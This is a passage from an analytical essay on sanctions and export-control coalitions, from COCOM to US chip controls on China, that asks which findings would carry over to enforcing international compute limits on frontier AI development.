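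An effect of −0.012 is also tiny. If it is the effect of one more year in a logit model, each year lowers the odds of success by 1.2 percent. A sanction with a 30 percent chance of success would still have about a 28 percent chance after ten more years. This reading is rough because the underlying studies measure duration in different ways, but it gives little support to the idea that waiting greatly reduces a sanction's chance of success.

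Many sanctions are short because they worked, so a correlation between short duration and success does not by itself show that sanctions weaken over time. Neither meta-analysis can remove this problem. The estimates are also not very independent, since 84 percent of those for duration come from versions of the Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott (HSE) data.

The result for prior relations is stronger and supports Drezner's claim that friendly targets concede more. But that variable also showed the most publication bias of the three, and studies based on TIES reported weaker effects.

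### Measuring the lost trade

Studies of trade flows measure economic pressure more directly than studies of whether sanctions succeed. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) estimates that complete trade sanctions cut trade between sender and target by about 58 percent. Older methods gave smaller estimates, partly because they compared newly sanctioned pairs of countries with pairs whose trade was still responding to earlier sanctions.

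Kwon and colleagues also followed trade after senders lifted the sanctions. When sanctions had lasted six years or less, trade rose above its earlier level. After longer sanctions, it showed little sign of returning even to that level. This fits the argument that once an economy has adapted to sanctions, adapting back is costly. It could also mean that senders keep sanctions longest on the countries they have the worst relations with, whose trade would have recovered slowly anyway.

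Trade between sender and target is an incomplete measure of harm because the target may be buying the same goods elsewhere. Research on Russia shows how much difference such substitution makes.

Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions imposed in 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24 percent, compared with its trade with other countries. The same model gives about 19 percent for the 2014 sanctions, with more uncertainty. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey rose more than ordinary trade diversion would explain, and trade with India rose the most. Yalcin and colleagues think these gains might outweigh Russia's losses, but they warn that the size of the estimates depends on which countries serve as the comparison. They also combine 2022 and 2023 in a single estimate, so their results do not show whether the effect grew or shrank.

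Egorov and colleagues do trace the change over time. They matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries to Russian customs records for about 6,000 product codes. The banned goods had made up 36 percent of the value of Russia's imports before the war. They then compared banned imports with imports that remained legal, and firms that had relied on the banned goods with firms that had not:

| | Average effect | Change up to December 2023 |
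|---|---|---|
| Banned imports from sanctioning countries | −62% | Reached nearly −80% |
| The same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey | About +150% | Kept growing |
| The same products from all countries | −27% | Persisted |
| Revenue of firms that had imported banned goods | −14% | Similar in 2022 and 2023 |

The direct effect of the bans grew over these two years, while evasion also increased. Most of the extra imports from friendlier countries were goods made elsewhere, particularly in the sanctioning countries, and rerouted. Egorov and colleagues estimate that rerouting and substitution made up for about half of the lost imports.

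The 24 percent that Yalcin and colleagues report is much smaller than the 62 percent here because it covers all trade with the sanctioning countries, including goods that were never banned.

The firms' losses are the best evidence against rapid adjustment. Revenue did not recover in the second year, and firms in science and technology lost about 20 percent. Egorov and colleagues add in a later version of their paper that competitors and new firms did not make up for the lost output. But they compare Russian firms with each other, so their results cannot measure how much the sanctions hurt the economy as a whole.

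Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) conclude in *The economics of sanctions* that the sanctions on Russia have so far failed to change its behaviour significantly. The measured harm to firms was about the same in 2022 and 2023, so fading pressure is a poor explanation for Russia's refusal to give way in those two years.

The type of sanction may affect how easily a target can adjust. Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* finds that trade sanctions pushed Russian trade towards countries such as China and India. Financial sanctions, including the removal of Russian banks from the SWIFT payment messaging system, reduced trade with both Western and non-Western partners, although other developments undermined the effect on non-Western trade. A firm that replaces a German supplier with a Chinese one still needs a bank that can pay the new supplier.

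### How fast does the pressure fade?

Nobody has established a general rate at which sanctions lose their force. During the 1980 grain embargo, other exporters replaced about half of the withheld American grain within six months. In Russia, rerouting and substitution also replaced about half of the lost imports, but the remaining shortfall lasted through the end of 2023. In the model of Iran, the economic damage from a single fall in oil income took roughly four to seven years to wear off. These figures measure different kinds of harm, so averaging them would make little sense.

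These studies suggest that a target can begin replacing a product within months when other countries sell it, and that the part it cannot replace may keep hurting for at least two years. It is unclear whether the harm to Russia has shrunk since 2023, because the data used by both Yalcin and colleagues and Egorov and colleagues end that year. Later estimates will also be harder to interpret, because pressure could fall through the sender's decisions as well as through Russian adjustment. Steptoe reports that by May 2026 the United States had disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture and temporarily eased some oil restrictions.

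Sanctions can reduce overall trade without reducing trade in the goods that matter most to the countries imposing them. Egorov and colleagues found that export bans did not reduce Russia's imports of critical components used directly in weapons, even though total imports of sanctioned products fell by more than a quarter.

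## Export-control coalitions, from Cold War technology to AI chips

Export controls prohibit unlicensed sales of particular critical technologies to a rival, often for decades. The United States and its allies imposed them on the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Today the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### Controls without a demand

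The TIES dataset counts a restriction as a sanction only if it comes with a demand for a policy change, which an export control may not. If a government withholds advanced chips because of what a rival's army could do with them, the rival cannot end the ban by releasing a prisoner or signing an agreement.

An export control of this kind ends when the senders give up, when the technology becomes too common to be worth controlling, or when the rivalry ends. Because it cannot end with the target complying, its success can be judged only by how much it constrains the target.

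A government can also start trading its export controls for concessions on other matters, which makes the controls work more like sanctions. The United States may have done this with chips. It eased its controls after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

### COCOM's lists and exceptions

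The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, started work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it operated. Members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They rarely argued about the first two. On the industrial list, they banned some goods outright, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored the rest.

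The lists were secret, so these counts of embargoed items are estimates from published national lists and interviews:

| Date | Items |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

CoCom's embargo list more than tripled by the middle of the Korean War, then shrank by more than half as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

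COCOM's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block an addition to the list or a sale. Officials met weekly in Paris to consider requests for exceptions and approved nearly all of them. In 1977, COCOM rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation.

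American companies accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions approved in 1978. They led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of exceptions in 1977. Europeans accused the United States of hypocrisy because it wanted the strictest embargo of any member but asked for exceptions most often.

COCOM was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. A member could declare a "national interest" exception and sell despite COCOM's refusal, but a State Department official thought this had happened only about twelve times in thirty years. That figure understates defection, because governments that expected a refusal often never submitted the sale for approval.

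### Why COCOM lasted

American aid helped create COCOM. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. It never did so, and at first it approved exceptions partly to avoid having to. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to $2.5 billion. COCOM survived for almost forty more years, so aid cannot explain why it lasted.

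Shared fear of the Soviet Union is a better explanation. West German, French and Japanese officials said in the 1970s that they would ban military exports even without COCOM. Japan also had its own reason to expect conflict, a territorial dispute with the Soviet Union. COCOM gave Japan the political cover that Drezner expects institutions to provide, because Japan could refuse by pointing to the COCOM list if China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell them ships or aircraft.

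COCOM fits Martin's theory of audience costs less well, because its members kept their commitments secret. German officials thought COCOM would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. Secrecy let governments take part in a policy they might not have been able to defend at home. Their delegates still met every week in Paris, so their reputation with other governments may have mattered more than public opinion.

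After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its COCOM partners to stop allowing exceptions to their export controls, according to the National Academies, even as the grain coalition was failing. COCOM's regular procedures probably helped, but its members were also giving up much less business than the grain exporters would have.

Firms were harder to control than governments. No member had left COCOM, but in the 1980s investigators discovered that a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Bown (2023) adds in *The Return of Export Controls* that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000, less than a millionth of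 its annual revenue.

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how COCOM's members achieved effective cooperation, but this did not guarantee that they kept technology from the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that COCOM failed to keep key technologies out of Soviet hands, and argues that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. However, COCOM's own control list did not grow steadily, and was much shorter in 1976 than in 1952.

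By 1991 the National Academies saw support eroding for controls on less sophisticated industrial goods. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and COCOM's members dissolved it in March 1994. Because the target no longer existed, a duration study would not classify the end of COCOM as compliance or capitulation.

### Chip controls since 2022

The United States is the primary sender in the coalition against China. The main steps up to December 2026 were these:

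- On 7 October 2022, the date given in the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), the United States announced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- In 2023 the partners followed. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands limited exports of some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print circuits onto chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.
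- In October 2023 the United States closed loopholes in its 2022 rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. From that November it also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that it confirmed this requirement in May 2026.
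- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).
- In April 2025 the United States halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits. It reversed this three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
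- In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)).
- In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.
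- In January 2026 the United States changed its licensing policy to allow these sales.
- In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American users.

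The November rule applies to chips for data centres that provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so it would take at least 570 of them to reach the threshold. The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster, because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

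No formal institution coordinates these controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and each makes its own export decisions. The Dutch and Japanese controls are national measures, so either government could change its controls without the others' agreement. Drezner would call this an ad hoc coalition and expect it to be fragile.

### Who loosened first

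In COCOM, the Europeans pushed for the large cuts in controls in the 1950s, while the United States became the main source of exceptions in the 1970s. In the coalition against China, the United States, the primary sender, was the first to openly loosen its controls. It allowed sales of H20 chips in 2025 and H200 chips in 2026, while the Netherlands and Japan are not known to have relaxed their 2023 controls.

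In Drezner's theory, backsliding comes from reluctant partners, so the theory does not predict this loosening. Attia and colleagues find that new leaders make senders more likely to capitulate, which fits better because the loosening began within months of a change of president. But the loosening was only partial, as the same administration kept its ban on the most advanced chips and later tightened the rules on remote access.

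Diplomacy also seems to have affected enforcement. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Bapat and Kwon expect governments to enforce weakly to protect their firms' market share, but the motive Trump suggested was to protect a trade truce.

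The partners disagree with Washington over whether to tighten export controls further. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He objected that the US bill, the MATCH Act, also covers technology that cannot make AI chips (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026). He said that large EU countries and the EU's trade commissioner support him (Nieuws.nl, *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act*, 2026).

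The bill is a clear example of what Martin calls coercion of a partner. By requiring the Commerce Department to act, Congress would make the threat harder to abandon. Yet successive presidents found ways to avoid using the Battle Act against allies, as Clinton did with the Helms–Burton Act. The Dutch seem to hope for something similar. If the bill passes, they plan both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

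The Netherlands never agreed to these additional limits, so refusing them is not backsliding. But when a coalition's leader keeps widening the controls, the coalition can end up in open conflict even if every member keeps its original promise.

### One supplier or many

An export ban is easier to maintain if few countries make the product. Suppose any one supplier could meet the target's whole demand, and each supplier's government has a 90 percent chance of keeping the ban, whatever the others do. The chance that every government keeps it is 90 percent with one supplier and 59 percent (0.9⁵) with five.

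An American attempt to stop a Soviet oil pipeline shows how hard it is to organize an embargo when several countries can supply the product. In November 1962 the United States asked its allies not to sell large steel pipes to the Soviet bloc. It made the request through NATO because it knew Britain would block the ban in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production.

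The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced tools for printing chips, and it has never shipped one to China. The United States had to persuade only the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and no other company could take the business.

A sole supplier also bears all the lost sales from an export ban. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and Sjoerdsma warned that the MATCH Act could end ASML's business there. If a loss that large cut a sole supplier's chance of holding firm from 90 percent to 59 percent, it would be no more reliable than a coalition of five suppliers that each had an independent 90 percent chance. So far the Dutch have kept the EUV ban but resisted wider limits on older machines, where they have more sales to lose.

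Having few producers helps less with controlling exports of finished chips. Nvidia dominates the market, but once it has sold a chip, many companies abroad can resell it or rent out its computing power. The primary sender then needs cooperation from countries that make no advanced AI chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### The effect on China's chip supply

The available figures cover only parts of China's supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment uses about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips. The controls have clearly failed to stop large numbers of chips, but the figure does not show how many more China would have bought without them.

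Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, although the US government still allowed such sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A dataset that recorded only the law would show looser controls throughout 2026 but not the end of these sales.

The November rule seems to have had some immediate effect on rented computing. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then. Some of it may resume under licence. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

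Measuring the constraint on China would require a yearly estimate of all the computing power available to it, including imports, smuggled chips, rented capacity and domestic production. Domestic production is especially hard to interpret because the controls may increase it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the Soviet Union did respond to the pipe embargo this way.

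## Which variables carry over to limits on AI development

No international agreement yet limits the development of the most capable AI systems, so there is no record of a coalition enforcing one. But researchers have published draft agreements, and several specify what would happen to a violator.

### What the proposals would enforce

Most proposals limit the computation, or compute, that a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and report thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

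The draft by Scher and colleagues has unusually detailed enforcement clauses. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would rule on violations. The response to a suspected violation would escalate as follows:

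- The accused state must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
- As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are also allowed against states that never joined.

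The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself. Other members could still impose their own sanctions on either country, but they would be an ad hoc coalition, the kind that did worst in Drezner's tests.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two kinds of response to violations in earlier proposals: sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, and digital keys that let members shut down each other's AI chips. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, so the great powers would face only minor material penalties, and their main reason to comply would be their reputation.

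*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes corrective measures and closer monitoring for a first offence. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body and could lead to export controls and loss of access to shared computing. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of government AI safety institutes authority to pause any project with unacceptable risks.

Other texts do not specify how to treat a state that violates the limits. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, has 1,171 signatories from AI companies but specifies no limit or penalty. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI and threaten developers with up to 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). That could deter American developers, but it would not settle what to do about a foreign government.

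### Comparing the variables

No study has tested the sanctions findings on an AI agreement, so the last column of this table consists of inferences.

| Variable | AI counterpart | Sanctions evidence | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Denying a violator chips, or persuading it to stop | Moderate: UN sanctions constrained more often than they coerced, but on an easier scale | Yes |
| Conflict expectations | Rivalry between the United States and China | Good on who sanctions whom, mixed on who concedes | Partly, because the rivals would also be the enforcers |
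| Number of senders | Number of states enforcing the limits | Good: no consistent effect on success | Yes |
| Concentration of suppliers | The few makers of advanced chips and their parts | Weak: a few cases and simple arithmetic | Yes, for new chips |
| Institutional support | A council with inspectors | Good for a link with success, weak on the cause | Uncertain |
| Number of demands | Compute limits alone, or with a research ban | Weak: few relevant cases | Probably |
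| Default rule on expiry | Unlimited duration, or a fixed term | Moderate: clear cases, few statistics | Yes |
| Monitoring | Chip tracking and inspections | Weak: monitored sanctions last longer, for unclear reasons | The statistical finding does not |
| Leadership change | New presidents or party leaders | Moderate: new leaders make Western senders likelier to give up | Yes for the United States, unknown for China |
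| Target adjustment | Smuggling, domestic chips, more efficient training | Good that it happens, weak on its speed | Yes, and it may be faster |
| Costs to senders | Lost chip sales and lost benefits of AI | Good: no consistent effect on success | Doubtful, because the costs could be far larger |

Supplier concentration is the most encouraging of these variables. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. A ban on new chips could therefore survive a defection. Suppose that Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each have a 90 percent chance of keeping to the ban, whatever the others do. A violator can get new chips only if Taiwan defects and South Korea or the United States does too. The chance of that is 0.1 ×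 0.19, or about 2 percent. With the five interchangeable suppliers of the previous section, the ban had a 41 percent chance of failing.

This calculation leaves out existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Smuggling adds to the problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

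Drezner's theory implies that the United States and China would sanction each other readily but concede little. Both would have some leverage, though probably not the same amount. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts China's exposure to disruptions in semiconductor supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. In Drezner's model, a gap like this should help the United States win larger concessions. The gap also gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry before it agrees to anything.

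According to spatial theory, a second demand gives the target a way to split the coalition, but limits on AI development may need two. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute, because better algorithms could otherwise undo the compute limit. A violator might open its data centres to inspectors but refuse to stop its research, and members worried mainly about large data centres might accept that. Dropping the research ban would keep the coalition's demand simple, but the compute limit would then need constant revision as algorithms improved.

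Voting rules should transfer well, since they work the same way whatever the coalition is trying to stop. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and amending it requires consensus on the Council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place as long as both remained members. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. He also warns that a simple expiry date would let developers prepare to expand as soon as it passed. The EU's experience suggests that if renewal required a vote, the government least worried about a lapse would have the strongest bargaining position.

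The veto that closed the UN's expert panel on North Korea is a better guide to monitoring than the statistics are. An AI agreement could avoid a similar veto by giving inspectors a mandate that lasts as long as the limits. Scher and colleagues add another safeguard by letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort. This matters because their proposed Council could approve inspections of suspected sites only by consensus.

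Leadership change may be the hardest variable for an agreement to guard against. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades. The United States would hold five presidential elections in twenty years, and any of them could elect a president who disliked the agreement. The chip controls loosened soon after one change of president.

### Enforcers that want the forbidden capability

The main enforcers of an AI agreement would also be the states best able to build what it forbids, and they might expect large military or economic gains from doing so. By contrast, the states that sanctioned Iraq for seizing Kuwait did not want Kuwait for themselves. A state that breaks an AI agreement might also gain a lasting advantage over every other member, whereas leaving an ordinary sanctions coalition restores some trade.

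In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) argues that this temptation makes any agreement seem unstable. He proposes that states publicly agree to make the punishment for defection larger than the advantage it brings. A proportionate punishment would be too small partly because a violator might escape detection. If a violator expects to gain 10 units and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, a punishment of 10 units reduces that expected gain by only 5 on average, so the punishment has to exceed 20 units to deter it.

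Such a large punishment may not be credible, because carrying it out would also hurt the senders, and a violator with a decisive lead might be able to resist. Manheim suggests that the commitment could also guide a future superintelligence in remedying the defection that created it, but governments could hardly rely on that.

Russia is a partial precedent. It wanted North Korea's weapons and undermined sanctions on the country without formally leaving the coalition. By analogy, a government that wanted a forbidden AI system would have more reason to obstruct inspections than to announce its withdrawal. The agreement's membership list would therefore be a poor guide to whether the agreement was working.

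### Targets that agreed to the rule

Sanctions often enforce a demand that the target has never accepted, whereas a party to an AI agreement would have signed the rule, declared its chips and admitted inspectors. Its consent would give enforcers options that ordinary senders lack, such as requiring it to hand over hardware whose location they already know. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option but leave it out of their draft. Under it, the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. With a written limit, a violator would also know what it must do to end the sanctions, and sanctions with clear requirements tended to be shorter in the IST data.

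A good compliance record could be misleading. The first states to sign would probably be those that expected compliance to be easy, so their record would be little evidence of how a government that badly wanted to break the rule would behave.

States can also withdraw their consent. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. He worries that a state outside the agreement could catch up while members were still waiting to leave. A longer notice period protects the remaining members better, but it may tempt a worried government to cheat in secret instead of leaving.

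North Korea shows that signing a treaty can end up making little difference to a state's behaviour. It withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Once a state has rejected a rule it signed, enforcers face much the same problem as with a state that never signed, and findings about stubborn targets probably apply to both.

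### When one violation is too many

A UN sanction can count as an effective constraint even if the forbidden activity continues. Scher and colleagues need a much stricter standard, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could lead to human extinction.

Small risks add up quickly under this standard. Suppose ten states could each break the limit, and enforcement keeps each one's chance of doing so to 2 percent a year. The chance that nobody breaks it for ten years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, enforcers would have to cut each state's yearly chance to about 0.1 percent. Sanctions research cannot show whether any measure is that reliable, because it mostly estimates average effects, and a good average can hide a serious failure, such as the weapons components that still reached Russia.

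A violator could also finish a training run before sanctions had any effect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. A hidden facility with 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. In the HSE data, most successful sanctions took more than a year.

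However, the legal limit can be set below the point of no return. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit cautiously, slightly below the compute used for several near-frontier models of 2025. A state that slightly exceeded it might produce nothing more dangerous than existing models, and the others could still seize its chips before it attempted a larger run. With this margin, a single violation would not necessarily be irreversible, and ordinary findings about constraint become more relevant. But a lower limit also forbids more AI systems that would be useful, which gives governments another reason to leave.

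### A faster clock

Sanctions last about five years on average, and AI technology can change a great deal in that time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates, from five tests of mathematics, science and games, that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. If sanctions made computing ten times as expensive for a target, falling costs would offset the increase in about 11 months.

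That estimate is for the cost of running models. For training, Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the fall at about sixfold. The cost of training could fall faster than either figure if chips also get cheaper.

| What falls | Fall per year | Time to offset a tenfold rise |
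|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a given score, on average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| The same, when AI has just reached the score | 75-fold | 6 months |
| The same, two years later | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Training compute for a given capability (Epoch AI) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Training compute for a given capability (Scher and colleagues) | 3-fold | 25 months |

The estimates for running costs are uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

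The effect of falling costs on enforcement depends on the aim of the sanctions. Sanctions meant to keep a rival behind could keep working for years, because the senders' costs fall as well and the target would still pay ten times as much as they do. An AI agreement aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, and sanctions with that aim would weaken every month.

Hardware limits weaken in a similar way. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A target without large data centres could therefore soon run models about as capable as those that recently required them.

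The pace also affects how often governments must revise the rules. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. A model that now requires a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 10²² after about four years, and developers could then train it without monitoring. The ban on research is meant to stop this decline, and a technical body could adjust the rules between conferences unless a Council member vetoed the change. Scholefield and colleagues note that *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a review at least once a year, while other researchers suggest one every couple of months.

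### Does sanctions research mislead here?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason to think that sanctions are the wrong comparison. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. These invented payoffs show how this differs from a prisoners' dilemma:

| One state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
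|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, believing superintelligence is a prize | 6 | 1 |
| Race, believing superintelligence endangers its builder | 2 | 1 |

A government that sees superintelligence as a prize does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only a penalty can stop it. A government that sees it as a danger will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, so it needs reassurance more than the threat of punishment. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that rational states in this second position are unlikely to need enforcement.

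On this view, nuclear inspections would be a better model than sanctions. Scher and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to check that states are not diverting nuclear material. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly also hold that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). Inspectors could even enforce the limits directly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once chips are in monitored facilities, operators can cut their power, which works without changing anyone's mind.

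This argument depends on what both governments believe. If only one sees superintelligence as a prize, it will race. The other, expecting this, will race too, because racing gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Cutting the power also requires access for inspectors, which a determined violator could refuse.

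Nuclear inspections have not made sanctions unnecessary. The Security Council imposed sanctions on both Iran and North Korea when they came into conflict with the inspection system. Scholefield and colleagues cite research in which treaties worked better if they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. An AI agreement would mainly concern security, so this research offers only limited support for including penalties.

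The critics are probably right that the success rates of past sanctions are a poor guide to limits on AI. Those rates come mostly from disputes over policies that targets had already adopted, whereas an AI agreement would try to prevent something nobody has yet done. The research on how governments imposing sanctions deal with each other is harder to dismiss, because even governments that shared a fear of superintelligence would have to decide who could end the inspections, what would happen if they couldn't agree on a renewal, and how to respond if a new leader wanted to leave.
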